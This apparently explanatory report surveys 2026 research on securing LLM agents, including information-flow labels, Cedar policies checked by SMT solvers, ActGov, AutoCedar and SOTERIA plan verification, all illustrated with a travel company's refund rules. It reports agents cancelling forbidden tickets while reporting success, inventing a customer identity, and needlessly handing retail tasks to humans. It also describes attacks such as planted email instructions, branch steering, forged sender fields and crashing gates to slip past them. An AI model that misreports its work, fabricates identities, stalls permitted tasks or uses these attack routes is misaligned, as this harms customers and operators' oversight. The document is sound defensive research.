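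SPILLWAY always allows targets named in the user's task. A developer might naturally pass the customer's email to the agent as the task, and SPILLWAY would then treat any card number in the email as the user's own choice. To prevent this, the company has to supply its standing order as the task and treat the email as tool output.

### Other ways to relax a label

The program above has a second untrusted value, the answer in `kind`, which decides whether the cancellation happens. Costa and colleagues suggest accepting such answers when they can carry very little information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, so neither has room for a planted instruction or a card number. But even one bit can do serious harm, such as by cancelling a flight, and ten yes-or-no answers together can distinguish 1,024 cases.

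A person can also endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a sensitive action. Endorsing the email takes one decision instead of ten separate approvals, but a reviewer who misses a planted eleventh item authorises that too.

Garby and colleagues let the planning model write endorsements into its program before it sees any untrusted data. With Qwen3.7-plus, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, compared with 30 when it could not endorse anything. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The attack relied on the endorsement, and the agent blocked it when endorsement was unavailable.

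Lowering a confidentiality label is called declassification. The travel company would need to declassify a passenger's details to send them to a hotel that is not on the list of permitted readers. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Their agent instead asks for approval of the particular call. Its policies also let private data leave without approval if the decision to send it was based entirely on trusted information, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure.

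Mistakes in the tracking code create unintended exceptions. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a sentence, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. If the travel agent sent the payments agent the message "refund this card" with the card number filled in, the number would lose its label. They also found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so a program can reveal a secret through a variable it leaves unchanged.

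To rule out such errors, they designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every endorsement is a visible instruction that an auditor can look for. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that secret data cannot affect the public output of any program in this language, except that an observer may learn something from whether the program finishes. Endorsing untrusted data does not weaken that guarantee. But the proof depends on developers labelling the sources correctly and placing checks on the sensitive tools.

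### What an attacker can still do

Even with perfect tracking, untrusted text can corrupt any output the agent produces from it. Costa and colleagues point out that an attacker could use an email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. In the travel company, a line planted in an email could make a complaint appear as praise in the weekly report to managers. A policy could forbid untrusted text in the report, but then the report could not summarise emails.

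An attacker can also steer the agent among actions the company permits, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a planted line can make the quarantined model output "cancel" when the customer asked a question. CaMeL's program then takes a branch that the planning model wrote and cancels her flight without violating control-flow integrity. The confirmation link suggested earlier would still prevent this, because it does not depend on how any model interpreted the email.

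Labels may be assigned incorrectly in the first place. If the company labels whole booking records "trusted", that label also covers the name field, where a stranger posing as a customer could enter malicious instructions. Automatic labelling is not yet accurate enough to replace a developer's judgement. On 20 real MCP tools, Fan and colleagues found that their program assigned the correct origin 77.4% of the time and the correct role to an argument, such as recipient or message body, 87.1% of the time.

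Labels can also disappear when a model paraphrases or merges texts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer but could block much of an agent's useful work.

None of these designs protects against hostile text from sources they assume are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues exclude poisoned tool descriptions and malicious users from the attacks they address, and say that CaMeL and FIDES do too.

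The hardest tasks are those whose instructions legitimately arrive in untrusted text, such as "pay the bill in this file". Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as requiring the agent to decide its actions from data it retrieves. A label cannot separate a genuine bill from a forged one if both arrive by the same route. Garby and colleagues found that the few attacks still counted as successful against four independently built systems were either of this kind or involved disputes over scoring, and they regard this kind of attack as a limit of the whole approach.

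Every email to the travel company is a task of this sort. The company can handle these emails because it knows in advance what customers usually want, so it can write the short list of permitted requests itself and send anything else to its staff. An agent that has to carry out any request it receives by email could not use that solution.

### Labels on fields and data that poses as trusted

Labels on individual fields partly solve the problem of planted data, in which the body of an email imitates a separate message from the finance desk. If the tool attaches labels before it converts the email to text, the forged sender is labelled untrusted along with the rest of the body. The forgery then has no effect on a monitor that reads the real sender field. *SPILLWAY* reports that planted data defeats most defences tested against it, but not CaMeL with its strict policy.

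This works only if developers label the fields separately. In Microsoft's bug-report example, one label covers the title, body and author's name, which is safe but means the agent can't treat the author's name as trusted. *Causality Laundering* describes the same loss whenever fields inherit the label of their parent object.

The protection also fails if the model reads the mixed text and the harness then treats the model's conclusion as trusted. After reading the forged email, the model may report that the finance desk approved the card. The harness must label that report untrusted because the email was in the context when the model wrote it.

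An email's sender field can be genuine and still hold an attacker's address, because the attacker can write from his own account. In a test of this case, SPILLWAY collected the attacker's address as a legitimate identity. Only one of the 126 attacks worked against an undefended agent. The agent proposed the call the attacker wanted only when SPILLWAY's pattern rules were off, and the target check then blocked the call because the planted text repeated the address. An attacker who left the address out of the text and asked the agent to reply with a passenger's itinerary might have passed the check. The sender field identifies who wrote the email, but the company still needs a rule that states what that person may ask for.

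## Writing rules for tool calls and proving properties of them

The company could put such a rule in the model's instructions, where it holds only as long as the model follows it, or in a separate program that checks each tool call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends the second option, and its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. If the program's rules are in a sufficiently simple language, engineers can also prove properties of them before the agent handles its first email.

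### A refund rule in Cedar

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that applies Cedar to agents. A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool request and checks it against the rules before letting it through. Staff can write the rules in English, and the service converts them to Cedar.

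The travel company's refund rules might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"service",
        action == Action::"refund",
        resource is Booking)
when { context.amount > 0 &&
       context.amount <= resource.price &&
       context.card == resource.card };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 }
unless { context.approved };
```

In Cedar, the principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what the request affects. "Context" means the details of one request, not the text a model sees. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AutoCedar*). It therefore denies any request that no rule covers, and a forbid always overrides a permit.

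The company also writes a schema that lists the fields and their types, so that Cedar's validator can reject a rule with a misspelt field. The validator cannot check where a field's value comes from. The amount and the card come from the model's proposed call, while the price and the card on file come from the booking database. The `approved` field must come from the harness's record of what a named person approved, because if the model could fill it in, a planted line could get the model to mark a refund as approved.

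### Asking a solver for a forbidden call

An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or shows that none exist. To prove that refunds go only to the original card, an engineer asks the solver for a refund that the rules permit and that goes to a different card. It would have to meet all of these conditions at once:

- amount > 0
- amount ≤ price
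- card = card on file
- amount ≤ 200, or a person has approved the refund
- card ≠ card on file

The third and fifth conditions contradict each other, so the solver reports that no such refund exists. This result covers every amount, card and booking, including cases that nobody thought to test.

Now suppose a developer adds a second permit for customers whose card has expired, which allows a refund of up to the full price to any card. Given the same question, the solver would now find an answer, such as a $180 refund on a $180 booking, to an unknown card, with the "expired" field set to true. This is a counterexample, a specific call that the rules permit and the property forbids. In this case, it is the refund planted in the white text.

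Cedar, unlike some programming languages, allows such questions to be settled automatically because its designers deliberately limited what a rule can compute, as Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) point out in *RAISE*. It comes with a compiler that turns rules into conditions for a solver, and engineers can use this compiler for three kinds of check.

| What the company wants to know | What the solver looks for |
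|---|---|
| Does any permitted call break a stated property? | A call that the rules permit and the property forbids |
| Do the rules block something they should allow? | A call that must go through and that the rules deny |
| Does a change grant anything new? | A call that the new rules permit and the old ones deny |

The second check matters because a rule set that denies everything satisfies every prohibition. It also exposes conflicts. Suppose one requirement allows refunds only on cancelled bookings and another forbids them on cancelled bookings. Cedar raises no error, because a forbid rule overrides a permit rule, and the company may learn of the conflict only when customers complain. AutoCedar, a tool by Vatsa and colleagues, looks for such conflicts before anyone writes the final policy. It uses the solver to check whether any request can meet all the conditions for a permitted action.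 If none can, it removes conditions one at a time until it isolates a minimal set of conditions that contradict each other, and returns that set for review.

The third check would stop the expired-card exception, because the exception permits refunds that the old rules denied. It would pass a change that lowers the approval threshold from $200 to $150. But it compares only the rules, not the data they use. If the company lets customers edit the card on file through a web form, the check would miss the new power this gives customers, because the rules stay the same.

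All three results hold for the model as written, meaning the rules, the schema and the stated property. They do not show that the harness passes the correct card to Cedar, that the refund tool pays the card it receives or that every refund goes through the check.

### ActGov: from drafted rules to checked ones

A rule about whether an action serves the user's request is harder to give to a solver than a rule about a card number, because the evidence is spread over pages of text. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed call to a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. One record shows whether the tool is on the list for the current task, another whether the action sends data out, and another whether an argument came from the user, from planted content or from elsewhere.

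ActGov then builds its rules as follows.

1. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks.
2. An SMT solver called Z3 searches for a combination of record values, *r*, and a decision, *v*, that the rules produce and that breaks a safety assertion. In symbols, it looks for *r* and *v* such that Domain(*r*) ∧ Rules(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*).
3. If it finds one, the drafting model revises the rules and the solver searches again.
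4. When no assertion has a counterexample, administrators review the rules and freeze them.
5. During a run, ordinary code fills in most of the records, a language model fills in the rest, and ordinary code applies the frozen rules. The solver plays no further part, so it causes no delay.

In the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. The researchers used half of each benchmark's attack cases to develop the rules and the other half to test them, with four models running the agent. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 6.9% of cases without a defence and in none with ActGov. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks that often contain legitimate instructions from third parties, ActGov cut the rate from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. When there was no attack, ActGov lowered the share of tasks agents completed by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and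 by up to 17 points on AgentDyn.

These results depend heavily on rules written for the specific tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under AgentDyn's own rules. When they applied AgentDyn's rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 76% to 22%. A company that adds a tool should therefore expect to write new rules for it. Human review also seems to matter. When models drafted rules for AgentDyn without human review, using half the development cases and five rounds, attacks still almost never succeeded, but completion ranged from 28% to 53% depending on the drafting model.

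The solver's guarantee applies only after the records are filled in, and a language model still fills in some of them, including where an argument came from. If planted text causes the model to record the attacker's card as the user's own choice, the rules can permit the refund even though the proof is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model makes fewer mistakes when it only picks from a short list. That is plausible, but their tests used the benchmarks' own attacks, which were not designed to fool this step. FIDES attaches labels in ordinary code, so it avoids the problem wherever the code can identify the source.

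### Two refunds of $200

The Cedar rules above contain a mistake that the solver did not reveal. The company's second rule limits total refunds on a booking to the price paid, but the Cedar version compares each refund with the price separately.

Suppose a customer pays $300 for a booking. The engineer asks the solver to find a permitted refund larger than the price, and it correctly reports that none exists, because the amount would have to be both at most $300 and more than $300. The customer then receives a $200 refund, asks again and receives another $200. Each refund passes the check and is too small to need approval, yet the company has returned $400 on a $300 booking. The proof is correct, but the specification is wrong because it limits each refund and not the total refunded.

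The property has to cover the history of calls. If *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the refunds on a booking with price *p*, then after every refund *n* the company needs

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *p*.

With this property, the solver finds the fault as soon as the engineer asks about two calls. It looks for *a*₁ ≤ 300 and *a*₂ ≤ 300 with *a*₁ + *a*₂ > 300, and two refunds of $200 are one solution. To correct the rule, the engineer replaces the price condition with one that uses a running total:

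```
resource.refunded + context.amount <= resource.price
```

The first $200 still passes. The second would bring the total to $400, so Cedar denies it, although the customer could still receive $100.

An argument by induction covers any number of calls, whereas checking two doesn't rule out a problem with three. Let *R* be the running total of refunds. It starts at zero, which is no more than the price *p*. The engineer then asks the solver to find a single step that breaks this limit, which would require a state in which *R* ≤ *p*, a permitted refund *a* with *R* + *a* ≤ *p*, and a new total *R* + *a* that exceeds *p*. The last two conditions contradict each other, so no permitted refund can take the total above *p*, however many came before.

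This proof depends on a number that Cedar does not store. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that Cedar is stateless by design, meaning it decides each request without any memory of earlier ones. Their harness works out facts about the session, such as whether a call repeats an earlier one, and passes them to Cedar with each request. ActGov similarly records whether the agent has already been allowed to make a bank transfer. A yes-or-no record like that could block a second refund, but it cannot hold a total.

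The travel company's payment system should keep the total because two copies of the agent may act at once. It also has to add each refund to the total when it authorises the refund. If it waits until the payments agent reports completion, a second request can pass while the first is pending. The induction covers only the actions in the model. For example, if a customer receives a $200 refund and then switches to a $150 flight, the recorded price drops below the total even though no refund broke the rule. The solver can find this case only if an engineer includes flight changes in the model.

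### Turning prose into logic

The two-refund mistake arose when someone translated an English sentence into a condition. Language models now do much of this translation, which is the weakest part of the process because a solver checks whatever specification it receives, even a wrong one.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, older models kept the original meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into PDDL, a planning language. Two studies have since tested newer models on Cedar.

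Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements, each with a schema, and allowed one attempt at each. They counted a policy as correct if it passed every solver check in a plan prepared for that requirement. Vatsa and colleagues used 200 requirements and counted a policy as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy, which an ordinary program had compiled for each requirement.

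| How the policy was written | Test | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | Zhou and colleagues | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | Zhou and colleagues | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model trained for the task | Zhou and colleagues | 46.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna, writing directly | Vatsa and colleagues | 66.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna, using AutoCedar | Vatsa and colleagues | 89.0% |

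GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, so grammar is no longer the obstacle. Nearly all their failures were valid policies with the wrong meaning. Zhou and colleagues give a typical case. A finance manager can pay invoices only during business hours, and only if they have been approved. Being on the company's own network waives the approval requirement but not the business hours. A natural translation has one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the network. But the second permit leaves out the business hours, so a manager on the network can pay an invoice at midnight. One fix is to add a forbid for every payment outside business hours.

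The one-in-three figures may understate how well the models did. A language model helped build the plans that define a correct answer, and the researchers checked only a sample of these plans against the prose. Where a requirement is ambiguous, a policy can fail because it follows a different but reasonable reading. The failing policies were also often nearly right, and on average the two large models' policies passed 71% and 73% of the checks for each requirement. But Zhou and colleagues left out requirements that need totals or unrecorded history, so neither figure measures how often a model would get the refund total right. The requirements in both studies also began as structured specifications that a model rewrote as prose, which probably makes them clearer than a real company's handbook.

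Counterexamples help a model correct its work. Zhou and colleagues gave a second try to a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had written 42.9% of policies correctly. Its score rose by two percentage points when they told it only that it had failed, and to 64.0% when they gave it the failed checks and the solver's counterexamples. Specialised training also helps. When they trained the same model on 1,024 examples from one invented organisation with a fixed set of actions, its score on new combinations of that organisation's rules rose from 7.8% to 94.9%. The travel company has a similarly small set of actions, but it would first need about a thousand examples that somebody had verified.

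### What a high block rate can hide

Mondl and colleagues translated a longer policy, the 88 rules that Hong and colleagues had written for an agent that handles medical records. Their program first derives a Cedar schema from the agent's tool definitions, and a language model then drafts the rules. Ordinary code checks the draft for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect, while a language model checks whether it matches the written policy. The drafting model receives the results and revises the rules until they pass both checks.

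Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. To compare the two sets, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through their Cedar rules. Some of the Cedar rules came from the earlier study's code, not from the prose. In runs where the hand-coded rules were active, the Cedar rules still blocked something in 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with hostile prompts. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy.

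Among ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, Cedar blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the set-up. This does not show that the blocks were right, because a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked at least as many. Two rules fired most, 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a change, and the other requires the user to confirm the change. Both are sensible, but the study did not measure how many useful tasks an agent could finish under them. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that rules can be too narrow, and that developers may then switch the protection off.

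Their published rules also show how meaning can be lost between a tool call and a policy. A medical record can list several codes for one drug, but Cedar cannot pick an item out of a set. The harness therefore copies the first code into a separate field, and the rule checks only that code, so a proof about the rule would not cover the others.

### Reviewing a translation

Someone who knows a policy's intended meaning has to compare it with the formal version, which is hard to do for the whole policy at once. AutoCedar divides the work into small decisions.

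1. A reviewer approves the vocabulary, meaning the types, fields and actions that rules can mention.
2. The reviewer approves a map of which sentence in the document restricts which action. If the document leaves open whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks.
3. For each sentence, a model writes one condition. After automatic checks, the reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence and approves or rejects it.
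4. AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into a lower bound, the requests that the policy must permit, and an upper bound, beyond which it must permit nothing.
5. A model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against both bounds. If it fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen it and usually sees a counterexample.

The first step deserves the most care because every later check uses the terms it defines. Suppose the travel company wants to let only a booking's holder cancel it. If the schema records only that someone is a customer, any customer can cancel anyone's booking, and the solver will still confirm that the policy matches its bounds. The schema needs a field that links each booking to its holder.

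In the test with reference policies, AutoCedar finished 197 of 200 cases, and every finished policy passed its own checks. Yet 19 of them, about one in ten, had the wrong meaning despite a complete proof. In each of those cases the bounds were mistaken, usually because they required the policy to permit something that the reference denied.

A language model can take the reviewer's place in AutoCedar, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the tool with people in that role. It is not known how many of the 19 errors a careful person would have caught, or how long the review would take. When the bounds already existed, writing and checking a policy cost less than five cents and took under half a minute on average. Human effort grows with the length of the document. One real set of requirements in the study, for a medical records system, has 368 sentences about access. Reading them once,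 at a minute each, would take about six hours, not counting any discussion of the unclear ones. Later corrections take less work, because AutoCedar records which sentence each condition came from and withdraws approval only where something changed.

The travel company could also have two people translate its rules separately, then use the solver to find a call that one version allows and the other forbids. If one person read "above $200" as "$200 or more", the solver would find a refund of exactly $200 without approval. A refund clerk who can't read Cedar could still decide whether the rules should allow it. The method finds only disagreements, so it would miss the two-refund mistake if both people had made it.

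### Violations that raise no error

This work is hard to justify if the tools already reject bad calls or the model rarely makes them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines an airline benchmark where neither is true. The tools carry out any well-formed call, and the airline's policy appears only in the model's instructions. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failed runs ended with the wrong data in the database and no error from any tool. The agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success, with nothing in the tool results to alert the operator.

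The researchers added four gates, small functions that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. The gates cover cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers and changes to records that the agent has not read. Across 250 runs, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the booking and does not use the customer's account.

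A newer model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes. The gates rejected at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. The researchers did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero. In a retail benchmark whose tools already enforce their own rules, gates did not help.

Reddy and colleagues compared each call the gates rejected with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 rejections by the cancellation gate were right, but only two of the 42 by the baggage gate were. Both gates are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, so the baggage gate consistently rejects the same legitimate changes. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the results may be worse on new ones.

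Their gates let a call through if the gate crashes, whereas Mondl and colleagues' harness blocks the call. Letting calls through keeps the agent working, but an attacker who can make a gate crash can get past it. The travel company should block refund calls when a gate crashes, since a delayed refund is easier to put right than a stolen one. Before enforcing a new rule, the company could test it on live calls for a few weeks and have a refund clerk examine each call it would have blocked.

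## Verifying a plan and blocking unsafe calls

Even a correct gate can leave a customer worse off, because it checks one call at a time. Suppose a customer asks the travel company to cancel her flight and send the refund to a new card. The agent cancels the booking, which breaks no rule. The gate then blocks the refund because the card differs from the one on file, leaving her with neither a seat nor her money. If the agent had written down both steps first, a program could have rejected the plan before the agent cancelled the booking.

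Unlike a runtime monitor, plan verification requires the model to write its steps in advance and checks every path through the plan before the first call. CaMeL also has a model write a program in advance, but it checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches that call.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor has access to past calls and the proposed call, but not to later ones. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. A run that breaks a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair the violation.

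"Total refunds never exceed the price" is a safety property, but "every refundable cancellation leads to a refund" is not. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come, so the monitor can't enforce the rule by blocking a call. The company could require the refund to come before the cancellation, which a monitor can enforce, but it would then refund seats it had not yet released. The three-day deadline suggested earlier would also make the rule a safety property, but stopping the agent when the deadline passes would not pay the customer.

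Monitors do combine easily. Several running together enforce all of their rules, so the company can add one rule at a time.

Schneider's limit does not apply to compilers and theorem provers, because they analyse a description of everything a program could do. A written plan provides such a description, which is missing when a model picks each call only after seeing the previous result.

### SOTERIA: tools, rules and plans as formal objects

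*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan verifier with a runtime monitor. Both rely on two kinds of specification. A language model drafts the specifications from the written policy and the tool definitions, and people then correct them.

A tool contract has a precondition, which a call's inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the tool's result will meet. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification restricts the order of calls and the data that passes between them. For example, this one allows a cancellation only after a check that the customer has not flown:

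∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*f* : NoFlown. *f* ≺ *c* ∧ *f*.booking = *c*.booking ∧ *f*.result = true

In words, every call *c* that cancels a booking must follow a call *f* that checked the same booking and found no flown flights. Another specification requires the refund amount to come from a lookup of the same booking.

The model writes its plan as a set of states joined by transitions. A transition makes at most one tool call, and it may have a guard, a condition that must hold before the plan can take it. Every path ends either in success or in a safe stop. This is a simplified version of He and colleagues' example, for an airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

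```
LOOKUP:       booking = get_booking(id)             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(booking.created)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24                        -> DO_CANCEL
              if hours > 24                         -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id)                            -> DONE
```

Each step looks reasonable, but the plan never checks whether the customer has flown.

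A plan can also call a sub-plan, a standard procedure with its own contract, which the verifier has already checked. A request to cancel and refund then needs only a short plan that joins two sub-plans. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds with sub-plans produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### The proof that rejects the cancellation plan

For each state *s*, the verifier computes Σ(*s*), a formula that captures everything known about the plan's variables when the plan reaches *s*. Each transition adds its guard and the postcondition of its tool call to the formula. Where two paths meet, Σ(*s*) joins the formulas from each path with a logical OR.

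SOTERIA turns the plan into conditions for Dafny to check. Dafny is a program verifier that uses an SMT solver. In the table, *g* is a transition's guard and *P* is the precondition of the tool the transition calls.

| What Dafny has to prove | Condition | In the cancellation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every call meets its tool's precondition | Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P* | `cancel` receives a valid booking number |
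| No state is unreachable | Σ(*s*) has a solution | Some booking can reach CHECK_RULES |
| The plan never gets stuck | Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ | Every booking is at most 24 hours old or older |
| Every path obeys the policy | The policy holds for the calls made on the way to each end state | Fails, because no path checks for flown flights |

If the guards had been "fewer than 24" and "more than 24", the third condition would fail, because a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier would satisfy neither.

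The policy condition depends on earlier calls, so the proof uses a numbered log of calls to each relevant tool and a record of which tool results contributed to each variable. On the path through DO_CANCEL, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-flight checks has none. No earlier check can match the cancellation, so the proof fails and SOTERIA rejects the plan before any tool runs. The model is then told which specification failed and can retry, up to eight times in the main tests.

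The repaired plan needs both a call to the missing check and a guard that sends flown bookings to NOT_PERMITTED, because the specification requires the check to run and return true.

The policy has to hold for each completed path, so the verifier can also require later steps. One of He and colleagues' specifications requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier rejects any plan with a path that omits this step. The travel company could likewise require a refund after every refundable cancellation. The proof would show that the plan includes the refund request, but not that the payments agent will pay.

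The proof assumes that every tool contract is true. It also covers only plans without loops, and SOTERIA rejects any others.

### The monitor behind the plan

SOTERIA also checks each call during the run, because a model may depart from a verified plan and some plans still fail verification after the last retry. Its monitor adds the proposed call to the list of past calls and evaluates the specifications on the extended list. If the model tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message naming the missing check. Monitoring needs no solver, so it adds very little delay.

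After each call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result violates the postcondition, the monitor stops the run, because the proof relied on a false contract. By then the tool has already acted. A faulty tool could also report a cancellation that it never made, and the monitor would not detect this.

When the monitor blocks a call, the model can consult the plan, which the harness displays without the branches that earlier results have ruled out. The model may still make calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second booking, if they break no specification. In a stricter mode, it can make only the calls in the plan.

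### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and a command line. They used four models: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. No run with SOTERIA violated a specification.

A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation. On that measure, SOTERIA beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The alternatives were an ordinary agent and three kinds of runtime check. The table gives the results for two of the models.

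| Model and tasks | Ordinary agent, completed | Ordinary agent, completed without a violation | SOTERIA, completed without a violation | Cost per task, ordinary agent | Cost per task, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 | $0.154 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, long tasks | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 | $0.033 |
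| Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Opus 4.6, long tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |

The long tasks remained hard. Across the four models, agents with SOTERIA completed four to eight of the 43 tasks (9.3% to 18.6%). Without SOTERIA, Opus 4.6 completed 13, but broke a specification in eight of those.

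The largest gain was for Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, mostly because SOTERIA made the agent less hesitant to change orders. Without SOTERIA, it made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. In one, it looked up the customer, the order and the product, then handed over the exchange instead of making it. With SOTERIA, the plan specified which change to make and when. He et al. ran the models at a low reasoning setting where they had one, so some of this hesitation might disappear at a higher setting.

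On customer service tasks, SOTERIA costs more than an ordinary agent because it writes a new plan after each customer message. With GPT-5.4 mini, an airline task cost four times as much. Planning also added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model. The long tasks needed only one plan each, and they cost less with SOTERIA for all four models. Writing and checking the specifications took a few hours for each set of tasks.

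The monitor accounts for most of the improvement in compliance. In a test of SOTERIA's parts on airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, 74% of runs with an unverified plan were free of violations. Verifying the plan raised this to 80%, adding sub-plans made no difference, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. The share of successful tasks rose from 44% to 60% over the same steps. He and colleagues did not test their monitor without a plan, so it isn't clear how much the plan adds.

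The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, a runtime monitor that applies rules without a plan. In five repeated runs with a limit of three planning retries, SOTERIA succeeded on 50.8% of airline tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run of 50 tasks, while SOTERIA had none.

### What the perfect score measures

He and colleagues used the same specifications to block calls and to count violations, so a working monitor was almost bound to score 100%. The score shows that the monitor enforces the specifications, but not that the specifications match the airline's policy. They also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. This probably made the specifications more accurate, but it also fitted them to the test tasks. The travel company would have to write its rules before seeing most of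 the requests those rules would cover.

One of the airline specifications could let a violation go uncounted. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount without checking whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would break the policy and still count as compliant.

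### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict SOTERIA's results. In its experiments, a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the 165 tasks in an earlier version of the same airline and retail benchmark. Their verifier is a language model prompted to judge each proposed call. In the strictest of their three designs, one model plans the next step, proposes a call and judges the proposal against the written policy. It can revise a refused call, but if the verifier refuses three proposals in a row, the harness carries out the third.

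| Model and tasks | No verifier, completed | No verifier, completed safely | With verifier, completed | With verifier, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the table, safe completion was close to zero without the verifier and never lower with it. The result therefore does not show that enforcement reduces safe completion, although Dantas and colleagues list it as evidence of this in their survey. The study did find that agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

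Dantas and colleagues attribute the low figures to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, such as inventing a customer's identity. In an example from Sah and colleagues, a retail customer is reluctant to share identifying details. The agent looks up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepts it. But that agent had no verifier, so it did not invent the identity in response to a block.

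The verifier also seems to have missed many violations. The harness carried out a call after three refusals in only 28 of 1,980 runs, so the verifier must have approved nearly all the calls that a separate audit program later counted as violations. The verifier judged the text of each proposal and had no reliable way to tell where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

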